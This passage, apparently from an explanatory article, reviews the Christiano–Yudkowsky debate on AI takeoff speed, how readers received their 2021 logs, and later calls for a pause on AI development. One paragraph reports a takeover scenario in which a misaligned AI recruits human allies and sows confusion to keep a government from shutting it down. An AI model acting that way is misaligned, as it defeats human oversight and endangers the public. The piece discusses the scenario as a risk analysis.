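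The two camps now also want some of the same things. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) quotes Christiano on the AI companies' work on algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now." Patel reports that Christiano wants the pause to last until companies can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence partway through its development, and the companies could not slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

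In 2021 Yudkowsky worried, as Christiano does, that a careful developer who stopped would hand the technology to a less careful one. Yudkowsky's answer was a pivotal act, while Christiano's is security and a pause, which would let the careful developer stop without that happening.

His account of the takeover itself also involves conflicts among people. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut the AI down, the public might not know whether the problem was the AI, the government or a technology company. This AI is misaligned, so it is not a production web, but how far it gets still depends on how well institutions can cooperate and whether people trust them.

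The camps have moved closer on urgency and on the need for a pause, but they still disagree strongly about what will happen without one and about how much help weaker AIs can give. MIRI staff expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, but he hopes that AIs will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving one another. Yudkowsky had rejected a similar idea when Ngo suggested it in 2021.

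### How readers received the logs

Alexander found the central chat "kind of disappointing", because the two men spent most of it trying to find where they disagreed. His verdict was "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's doubling test a 69 percent chance of being met, a figure that had fallen by about 4 percent after the debate. A survey by Rafael Harth asked people to place themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), and the median moved from 5 to 7.

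A median of 7 is on Yudkowsky's side of the scale, so it supports only the second half of Alexander's verdict, though he treats the two results as similar. Both results suggest that the debate moved some readers towards expecting an abrupt takeoff, but neither measured whether anyone changed what they worked on.

Alexander ended with a warning from a commenter called Raemon against treating Christiano's world as the more hopeful one. Raemon argued that if power keeps shifting during a smooth takeoff, nobody can plan a pivotal act years ahead, and crude AI systems might kill everyone before a self-improving one appears. Alexander himself advised preparing for both kinds of takeoff, because the field lacked ideas more than money or people, and weighing their likelihood only where preparing for one took away from preparing for the other. Under that advice, a reader persuaded by the logs would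 usually have had no reason to change projects.

The format also limited the conversations' reach. One Effective Altruism Forum reader found the logs long and difficult, and recommended an exchange of comments between Christiano and Yudkowsky to others who had the same trouble. Another reader, who summarized one log for a competition at the University of California, Berkeley, first came across the conversations through Alexander's post. The summary repeats Alexander's advice to prioritize technical questions if takeoff is fast and governance if it is slow.

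Kulveit cited the debate as evidence that such disagreements are hard to resolve, since Christiano and Yudkowsky seemed hardly closer in late 2021 than in 2018. A commenter doubted that the two had discussed takeoff between those years. Thomas Larsen, another AI safety researcher, would like the field to rely less on the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff. He calls them very unclear in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* and mentions Christiano's doubling test as one of several definitions.

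Other people still refer to the 2021 conversations. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes's 2025 defence of an abrupt takeoff, wrote that much of the Yudkowsky and Christiano discussion would apply even to a type of AI very different from language models. The commenter expected somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a huge computer cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

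Many people revised their forecasts in late 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz attributes the revisions to a new report from METR, the group that began as Christiano's evaluations team. Christiano's work on measuring AI may therefore have changed more minds about the pace of progress than his argument with Yudkowsky did.

The logs are more clearly linked to a possible change in Christiano's own views. The Mathematical Olympiad bet grew out of his conversations with Yudkowsky, and he had said beforehand that losing it might make him think a hard takeoff more likely. But by the time he called for a pause in November 2026, he had also seen AI begin to automate AI research, which is a much more direct reason for alarm than a mathematics contest.
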